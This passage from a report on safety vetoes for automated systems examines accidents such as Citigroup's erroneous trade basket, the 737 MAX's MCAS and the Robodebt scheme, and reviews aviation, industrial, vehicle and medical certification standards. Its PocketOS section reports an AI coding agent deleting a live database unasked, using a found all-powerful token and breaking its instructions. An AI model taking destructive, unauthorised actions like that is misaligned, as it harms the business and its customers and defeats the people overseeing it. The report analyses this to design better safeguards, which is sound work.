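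The operator should draw many of the planted cases from harmful proposals that its software veto has missed, since the reviewer has to catch those. The company's 1% veto misses about 7 harmful proposals a year. If all 7 reach a reviewer who catches 90% of them, fewer than one a year gets past both. A reviewer who catches 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, would stop about one every three years.

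## Accident reports and operating records

Operators can test a veto only with cases they have thought of. Accidents provide others, and investigators sometimes record which checks were triggered, which were not, and who overrode them. Of six well-documented cases, only the deletion of PocketOS's database in 2026 involved an AI planner. People or ordinary software made the decisions in the other five, but the vetoes worked or failed for reasons that apply equally to AI.

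### Citigroup: a limit on each order but not on the total

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the entry created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traced the basket through the firm's systems. The table gives the figures from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

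| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

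Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion in orders before any selling began. Seven of those orders, worth $7 billion, failed only by luck, because data was missing and some markets had closed for a holiday.

The hard blocks let so much through because they checked each order separately. The main one stopped any share order above $2 billion, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. In principle, 349 orders could have added up to $698 billion without breaking that limit. The FCA calls a hard block on a basket's total value the primary preventive control for this kind of typing error. London had no such block, though Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013. A payments veto that checks each payment but keeps no running total has the same gap.

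Another hard block stopped orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but only if they went directly to an exchange rather than through the selling algorithm. According to the FCA, applying the same limit to both routes would have cancelled the entire basket.

Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and cut the limit on each share order to $250 million. With that limit alone, 349 orders could still total $87 billion. The new $4 billion block on the total prevents that but would still allow a basket almost 69 times as large as the trader intended. A limit low enough to catch smaller errors would also stop some genuine trades, so a soft veto has to cover totals below the hard limit.

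That soft veto failed. The order produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the others. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

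The trader had checked the size of the basket and seen the expected number. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields had the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. The missing market data that made the trader's check fail also affected the soft warning on the basket's total value. The warning displayed a message that the total could not be found instead of a figure, and it was at the bottom of the list of 711.

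A safety veto should stop the action when a number it depends on is unavailable, as the lunar rover's software does when it can't determine whether a precondition is met. At Citigroup, missing data instead produced a plausible number in one place and, in another, a warning that users could dismiss with one click.

Monitoring by other staff didn't help either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts it received in six seconds. That desk's staff were soon calling around to ask why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader found the error on a separate screen that tracked the firm's overall position. It showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million when it should have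 shown a holding of just over $1 billion.

The selling lasted just under 14 minutes. Within the first five, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### The warnings before the accident

The PRA's fine covered failures going back to April 2018. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and warned that this could lead to erroneous orders and disrupt the market. Three months later a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning of a real fault, and explained that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

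A veto is weak if the people it restrains can change it. Traders elsewhere in the firm could change their own limits, and between January 2020 and February 2021 they made about 985 changes to a cap on the size of price quotes without the approval that the firm's policy required. Thirty-one of the changes raised the cap. The traders didn't know they needed approval, so they probably weren't evading the policy deliberately.

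In 2021 Citigroup decided to switch off a check that duplicated one in another system. A software bug also switched off several other checks, including the one against duplicate orders. That May, the trading system began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share and had generated 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. An exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring team had received no alerts because the check that would have triggered them was off.

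A lack of alerts can mean either that a veto has had nothing to stop or that it has stopped working. Operators can tell which by regularly sending it a known bad action and checking that it triggers, much as they would plant test cases for a human reviewer. The test should run through every system in the chain. Citigroup tested its systems one by one, and the PRA found that testing the flow of trades across them could have exposed gaps in the controls. Entering a single absurdly large basket of trades in a test environment would probably have revealed the missing limit on total value.

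### PocketOS: a check on only one route

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. The agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

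Railway, the cloud provider, published its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on how the agent got permission. It found an API token, which works like a password for software, stored on a PocketOS machine. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove web domains. But it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, so Railway's servers accepted the deletion request as legitimate, even though nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

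They also agree that Railway's API, which agents mostly use, lacked a safeguard against accidental deletion. An instruction to delete a volume through the API took effect immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. On Railway's website, which people mostly use, a person had 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab says that users could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the creation process didn't make this choice obvious. As he describes them, these narrower tokens limit which part of an account a program can reach, but not what it can do there. He mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. So a token created to manage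 the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

The only safeguard against the deletion was the agent's instructions, which told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whatever the real cause. Both the incident and the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira support Crane's broader point that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

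At first the backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars the companies had no bookings for. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The lasting damage was much smaller than his first account suggested, although the rental companies had lost days of normal work.

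Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay makes an irreversible action reversible, but it is not a veto, because the request still goes through. Nobody has to judge whether a deletion is sensible, and delaying a harmless one barely affects the customer. However, somebody has to notice a harmful deletion in time. Crane noticed quickly because his business had stopped working. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would be over before anyone returned on Monday.

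Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this because an agent can do that too. Approval by text message would work if the agent has no access to the phone.

Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server with a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab overstates the protection this gives by claiming that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent that finds an API token can still call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did. The protection has to be in the API itself, which every route goes through, and Railway's 48-hour delay is now there.

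### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, has one of the best public records of any automatic override. *Auto GCAS*, a page from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the counts probably differ because one is older. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

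Auto GCAS, which is not an AI planner, predicts the aircraft's path from navigation and performance data and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it pulls the aircraft up at 5 g.

It does this at the last instant, because fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose. If it had intervened five seconds earlier in the 2016 incident, the aircraft would have been roughly 4,500 feet higher, where a conscious pilot might have been diving deliberately with plenty of room to recover. Pilots who were often interrupted like this would have good reason to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues list "nuisance freedom" among the properties of these systems, and say the general aim is to stay as close to the pilot's command as safety allows.

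A late trigger reduces false vetoes but leaves little margin for error. It is acceptable on the F-16 because engineers know how the aircraft will respond when it pulls up. Nobody can predict recovery that precisely for most office software, so vetoes there have to trigger earlier and will stop more harmless actions.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, so it isn't a hard veto. But it acts unless the pilot intervenes, so it can save a pilot who is unconscious. Citigroup's pop-up, by contrast, protected the firm only if the trader read it. An operator who has to allow overrides can copy Auto GCAS by making the safe outcome the default when nobody responds.

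Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that testers recorded 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the system entered service. By the rule of three, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.18% of pull-ups fail, provided that the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. The tests don't show how often the system pulls up when it shouldn't or fails to activate. The counts of aircraft saved don't show this either, and they leave out any crash that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this is a claim about capability, not a result from service.

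### MCAS: an override that trusted one sensor

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which also overrode pilots automatically and involved no AI, contributed to two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

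Indonesian investigators found that this sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The pilots brought it back up and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

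Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a false activation and switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done this. The two crews who died were also dealing with several other warnings, some caused by the same faulty reading. The sensor failure that required the pilots to step in therefore also made it harder for them to do so.

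Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too steep, and never lets it push harder than the pilots can pull. A veto needs stronger evidence before it acts if acting wrongly could do more harm. A payments veto that only delays one transfer for an hour can reasonably rely on a single database record. If the veto can also freeze a customer's account or reverse past payments, it should first confirm the facts with an independent source, and it should not repeat the action after a person has undone it.

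### Robodebt and MiDAS: debts without a working veto

In two government benefit systems, ordinary software, not modern AI, proposed debts, and the government demanded payment with very little checking.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits from January to June, this calculation gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. They appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, and the system calculated a debt.

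Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Robodebt passed this work to the people it accused, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they didn't reply, it charged them using the averaged figure, unlike Auto GCAS, which protects a pilot who does nothing.

The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. The government repaid that money and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. An error rate is hard to state because some of these people may have received too much benefit. An average could not prove that they had, so debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis.

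Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method didn't comply with the law. The scheme started in 2015 and expanded sharply in 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal or apply the ruling to other cases, and it continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had repeatedly failed to act on doubts about the scheme's legality.

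Michigan's MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for fraud. It spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter and treated the resulting mismatches as signs of dishonesty. It sent many questions to online accounts that claimants no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

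The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and about 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were false. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

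Cases that staff had handled had a lower error rate, which suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although those cases may also have been easier. More than four in ten were still wrong. Automation bias may explain some of those errors, but the agency's records don't show what staff checked or whether they had authority to reject a finding.

Simple sampling would have exposed the problem in the first week. In a random sample of ten of the software's findings, eight or nine would have been wrong on average. A benefits agency can discover a failure of this size with far fewer than 22,000 tests, but it has to check the findings and give somebody the power to stop the system.

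### Why the delays were so different

Businesses discovered their losses quickly. Citigroup's trader cancelled the orders in under 14 minutes, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of finding his database gone. Knight Capital's faulty trading software ran for about 45 minutes in 2012. In government, MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and Robodebt lasted more than four years.

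Many of the people harmed by the two benefit systems knew the debt was wrong as soon as the letter arrived, but each could challenge only their own case. The agencies could have stopped the systems, but they counted the debts as money saved. At Citigroup, the firm bore the loss, and the trader who noticed it could also cancel the orders. A public body should therefore record how long it takes from the first credible complaint to a decision on whether to stop the system. It should also settle in advance who makes that decision and what proportion of overturned cases would force a decision.

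Businesses that detect losses quickly can still be slow to find faults. Citigroup's London office went without the block on total value for nine years after New York had it, and nobody acted until there was an error that the block would have stopped. Companies can also leave harm undiscovered for years if it falls on customers in small amounts. A planner that overcharged each customer by £2 a month would resemble Robodebt much more than the Citigroup error.

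These cases also have a strong selection bias. Detailed accounts of Citigroup's failures exist because the error moved markets and two regulators could demand the firm's records. PocketOS became known because its founder wrote about it publicly, and Railway then had a reputation to defend. Lawsuits and official inquiries exposed the benefit systems. A business that discovers a harmful action years later may settle quietly, and one that never discovers it cannot report it. The contrast between minutes and years therefore partly reflects which cases become public.

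Accident reports also usually omit the occasions when a veto worked and the harmless actions it stopped. Records of aircraft saved have the opposite bias, because they count the successes. Neither source can provide a failure rate, because both leave out the total number of demands on the veto.

An operator can still use these cases to write tests for faults such as a missing price feed, a stray token or a sensor that is off by 21 degrees. To estimate failure rates, it has to keep its own complete log of every veto, every override and every harmful action found later. Citigroup's pop-up was producing much of that information in 2020, when the auditors found that nobody was reviewing the overrides.

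## Requirements for vehicles, aircraft, industrial plant and medical devices

Before putting a new aircraft, chemical plant, driverless vehicle or medical device into service, a company usually has to convince someone outside its design team that it is safe. Engineers in these fields used automatic protection long before AI planners existed, and their rules differ on how far a good veto reduces the evidence needed about the rest of the machine. The reduction is large for an inspection drone or a chemical reactor, but much smaller for a driverless lorry, which may have nowhere safe to stop, or an insulin pump, where a wrong dose can look normal for an hour.

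### Aircraft

Aviation authorities normally judge software by the record of its development. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and test it more thoroughly the worse its failure would be. A neural network doesn't fit this method because its behaviour comes from training data, and its individual weights can't be traced to written requirements.

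ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes a way to base the safety evidence on a monitor instead of the network. The standard, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, uses the Simplex arrangement of a monitor, a switch and an assured backup, and adds an "input manager" that checks incoming data before the other parts use it. The 2021 edition replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active.

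Suppose a neural network steers a drone that inspects a road bridge. The designers start with the harm the network could do at its worst, such as flying the drone into traffic. The severity of that harm sets the level of assurance for the monitor, the switch, the backup and the input manager. The network itself doesn't have to meet that level. (In one of ASTM's worked examples, a ground collision avoidance system like the F-16's, the part without assurance is the pilot.)

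The designers then choose a boundary that the drone must never cross, say 5 m from the traffic, and a trigger threshold farther out. ASTM requires them to count every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If the drone approaches at 4 m/s, the electronics react in 0.4 seconds and the motors slow it by 4 m/s every second, it covers 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 m before it stops. With another metre for error in the measured position, the monitor has to trigger 4.6 m before the boundary, which is 9.6 m from the traffic.

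The designers must also work out where this protection exists at all. ASTM defines its coverage as

(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

Each *R* is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one recovery action works, and each *M* is the set in which they have shown that one monitor detects misbehaviour. The drone is covered in any conditions that fall within at least one *R* and at least one *M*. It has no coverage under the bridge deck if its monitor relies on satellite positioning, though a laser rangefinder could add that space. If its only recovery action is to land, it also has no coverage over the river, which engineers could add with a second action, flying back to the bank. The operator may use the system only within its coverage.

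The formula sets a minimum requirement. It counts a place as covered if a monitor and a recovery action both work there, even if they deal with different hazards, so engineers still have to check that both address the same hazard.

The input manager must detect values outside their permitted range, and the backup may use only data that has passed the input manager's checks. An input manager would probably have helped at Citigroup, where a missing price feed produced a price of −1.

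This arrangement makes it much easier to change the planner. ASTM revised the practice partly so that a company could upgrade the network after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. A new monitor or backup would still need evidence at the full level. But a retrained network may approach the boundary more often, which would make the drone brake and turn back more often. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification, preventing rapid switching between network and backup, and not using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed planner. These are only recommendations, but the timing analysis and the coverage calculation are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the practice.

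Following F3269 is not enough by itself to gain approval. ASTM notes that when it developed the practice, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, the engineers who explained the thinking behind the revision, included a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employee, but that doesn't make the standard FAA policy.

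The FAA sets out its position in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan, not a regulation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and freeze before service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting where failure would do less harm. An applicant must still agree with the agency on how to show that a particular design is safe.

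The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for more evidence about machine-learning components. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and training that produced it. It therefore expects evidence that the data was representative and that the model can handle conditions absent from its training. It also expects monitoring in service for data drift or declining performance.

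EASA classifies AI by its relationship with its users. A planner that suggests a new route and leaves the decision to the pilot would be at Level 1. One that changes the route itself under the pilot's supervision would be at Level 2, and one that does so with little or no supervision would be at Level 3. The agency warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

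EASA states that a software tool aviation companies use on the ground may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, if an airline's planner proposes dates for engine inspections and a second program recalculates every deadline from the original maintenance records, the airline might need little evidence about the planner. The exemption shouldn't apply if staff check only one date in ten, or if they compare the planner's dates with a summary that the planner wrote.

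Most of EASA's material on AI is still guidance or proposal. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* reached its second issue in March 2024, and EASA published a proposed third issue in June 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. It says these specifications, which are also not yet binding, should maintain the current level of safety in aviation.

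### Industrial plant

Process plants have separated control from protection for decades. IEC 61511 is the standard for safety systems at plants such as refineries and chemical works. Its second edition was published in 2016 and amended in 2017. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats it as good practice, and the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has recognised the American version as good engineering practice under its rule for highly hazardous chemicals, though the standard itself is not a law. The operator has to satisfy these regulators and an assessment team that includes at least one senior person from outside the design project.

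Suppose an AI planner sets a reactor's temperature and the flow of ingredients through the ordinary control system, and a protective system with its own sensor, logic unit and valve cuts off the flow at 180°C. IEC 61511 requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the protection, though the two systems may share some parts if analysis shows that the protection still works. After a cutoff, the reactor normally stays shut down until somebody resets it, so the planner can't immediately retry with a slightly different temperature.

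The standard also limits how much credit the planner's side can receive. Unless the ordinary control system itself meets IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11.4 years. If the company will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years, the protective system can fail on no more than

11.4 / 10,000 ≈ 1 in 880 demands,

which falls in SIL 2. An excellent planner earns no relaxation of that figure. A bad one makes it stricter. If the planner saves energy by running the reactor close to 180°C and causes a trip every year, the protective system can fail on only 1 in 10,000 demands, at the strict end of SIL 3.

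The operator may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a software check inside the ordinary control system. An AI veto that shares a computer and sensors with the planner would usually be subject to that limit, however well it performed in tests.

Separating the protective system doesn't help if it is broken. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it didn't work because the people who installed and maintained it didn't understand that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The gauge and switch failed for different reasons, and nobody knew the switch had failed until it was needed. To find such hidden faults, IEC 61511 requires regular *proof tests*, which exercise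 the protective function from sensor to valve. An office veto needs regular testing too, as Citigroup's silent checks showed.

Before changing the protective system, the operator has to analyse the effect on safety, authorise the change and test again. A change to the planner gets less scrutiny under IEC 61511, but the operator should at least check whether the new version will cause more trips. In the example above, the increase in trips alone raised the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

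Factory machines will come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027. As of late 2026, manufacturers are preparing for it but don't yet have to follow it. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

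The design of the machine determines whether this requirement applies. If a robot arm uses a neural network to choose which box to pick up, and a conventional laser scanner cuts the arm's power when anyone comes within two metres, the network performs no safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, that network does perform a safety function and may trigger the outside assessment. Lawyers can still argue over whether a network frozen after training counts as self-evolving, but a manufacturer that keeps the scanner avoids the argument. If a factory owner later changes the software in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and the change creates a new hazard that calls for additional protection, the owner can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

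*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in safety functions more generally and contains no binding requirements. It classifies AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can do so with additional methods, or have no adequate method. It separately classifies each use by how close the AI comes to the safety function. The reactor's planner is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, because it changes how often the function has to act. It would count as having no effect only if it were separated and controlled well enough that its behaviour could not affect the protective system. The same joint committee's successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this analysis into requirements, with guidance and examples in separate parts.

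Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves the choice of technology to the site's operator, who must justify it in a safety case. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014, revised 2020) have no exemption for AI. For a computer-based safety system, ONR expects evidence that the software was developed well, and independent checks of the finished product. Developers of a neural network will find the first requirement hard to meet for the same reason that they find DO-178C hard to meet. ONR is also sceptical of claims of very low failure rates for similar systems that could fail together, and generally does not expect claims better than one failure per 100,000 demands. An operator that needs greater reliability has to add a different kind of system, as at Sizewell B. Operators must classify each modification by its importance to safety, and ONR can require operators to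 get its agreement before they make the most serious ones. Under these principles, AI will probably be used first where conventional protection would still work if the AI gave the worst possible output.

### Road vehicles

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. They aren't yet in force. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported that the secretary of the working party that drafted the regulation expects it to take effect in January 2027.

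In countries that apply the regulation, the manufacturer will have to convince a national approval authority, whose approval other participating countries will generally recognise. The manufacturer submits a safety case and evidence about its own safety management, and it must monitor the vehicles after they go on sale. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures than on fixed tests with pass marks. This makes sense because a manufacturer could train its planner to pass a published list of tests. But it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement, and two authorities could judge the same case differently.

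In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve vehicle types in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect. The UN forum has a parallel text for countries that work this way, listed as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a text, but may give notice that it can't. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*, the agency's last general guidance on automated driving dates from 2017, and it plans to replace that guidance chapter by chapter.

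UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, explains how to build and assess a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It sets no pass mark for driving. The case must cover each topic the standard lists or give a reason for leaving it out, and the standard requires an independent assessment. It also requires measurements in service that can prove a claim in the case wrong. For example, a manufacturer that claims its lorry detects pedestrians at night from 60 m might count how often the lorry first detects one at a shorter distance. Too many late detections would mean that the claim is false and the case must be corrected, even if nobody has been hurt.

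A separate veto can count towards meeting the safety requirements in parts of this system. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, lets engineers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. In one permitted split, a checker meets the strictest level while the function it checks meets only the company's ordinary quality standard. This is close to the F3269 approach, but harder to apply to driving. A drone can compare its measured position with a map, whereas a lorry's checker has to detect whether there's a cyclist ahead. If the checker gets its list of nearby objects from the planner's own cameras and neural network, both will miss any cyclist the list omits, and the split has little value. The UN approval covers the automated driving system as a whole, so the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the checker is independent enough.

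Deciding what the vehicle should do after a veto is the larger problem. Under the UN rules, a vehicle that can't continue should reach a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle comes to a full stop with its parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The rules themselves specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where.

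Stopping in a lane can cause the next crash. Suppose a driverless lorry stops just beyond a bend on a wet motorway, where following drivers first see it from 150 m away. A driver at 25 m/s (90 km/h) takes 2.5 seconds to realise that the lorry isn't moving, then slows by 3 m/s every second. The car needs

25 × 2.5 + 25²/(2 × 3) ≈ 63 + 104 = 167 m,

and hits the lorry. On a dry road, braking at 5 m/s², the same driver would stop in 125 m. Whether the lane is a safe state therefore depends on the weather, the bend and the attention of other drivers, none of which the lorry controls.

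Moving out of the lane can do more harm than stopping in it, even though pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

A safe state for one vehicle can also be a poor one for a fleet. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out and held up other traffic. The operator of any large system has to consider what happens if the same condition triggers every veto at once.

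The reporting rules may fail to collect evidence about unsafe stopping places. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineers' association's proposal to reword those rules, manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define "unsafe place". SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a vehicle leaving its operating envelope must aim for a safe place where traffic rules allow stopping. The guidance was due for formal adoption in November 2026, according to UNECE's *GRVA workshops on ADS status report*. In the meantime, an operator can record where each vehicle stopped, how long it stayed there and whether anyone had to swerve.

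Automated parking avoids most of this difficulty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows the EU to approve fully automated vehicles but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to register unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. A car at that speed needs about 11 m to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and dry-road braking as for the simple vehicle in the stopping-distance example above. Once stationary in a car park, it rarely endangers anyone.

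The parking rules can therefore be stricter about results. The car must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its direction of travel. Testers place the smallest object the car must detect in up to eight kinds of position, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, depending on which ones the car park has. The approval authority sets the pass marks, and the manufacturer alone remains responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the car park.

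After a software change, a manufacturer with a UN approval must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved. A separate regulation, No. 156, requires an audited process for this. If it does, the authority decides whether to extend the approval or ask for new evidence. In the United States, the manufacturer makes its own judgement and can still face a recall. Neither system automatically exempts planner changes that leave the checker unchanged, whereas F3269 aims to exempt them.

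### Medical devices

Before a company can sell most higher-risk medical devices in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence of how the device performs. This evidence can come from laboratory tests, results on stored patient data or a clinical trial, depending on the risk and whether a similar device exists. The FDA considers protective features as part of the device's risk controls, but a separate veto rarely removes the need to show that the treatment itself works.

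In the sepsis example, an outside check may be unable to recognise a wrong dose. Insulin pumps add the problem of delay, because insulin takes hours to have its full effect. Some pumps read a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjust the dose automatically. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by 2.5 mmol/L over a few hours. If the patient's level is a healthy 7 mmol/L and the pump delivers two units too many, the level will eventually fall by 5, to a dangerously low 2 mmol/L.

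If 30% of the effect appears in the first hour, the sensor reads 5.5 at the end of that hour, which is still healthy. A veto that stops the pump at 3.9, a common alarm level, acts only after glucose has fallen by 3.1. This is like braking a vehicle well inside its stopping distance, because the insulin already in the body will lower glucose by another 1.9 however quickly the pump stops.

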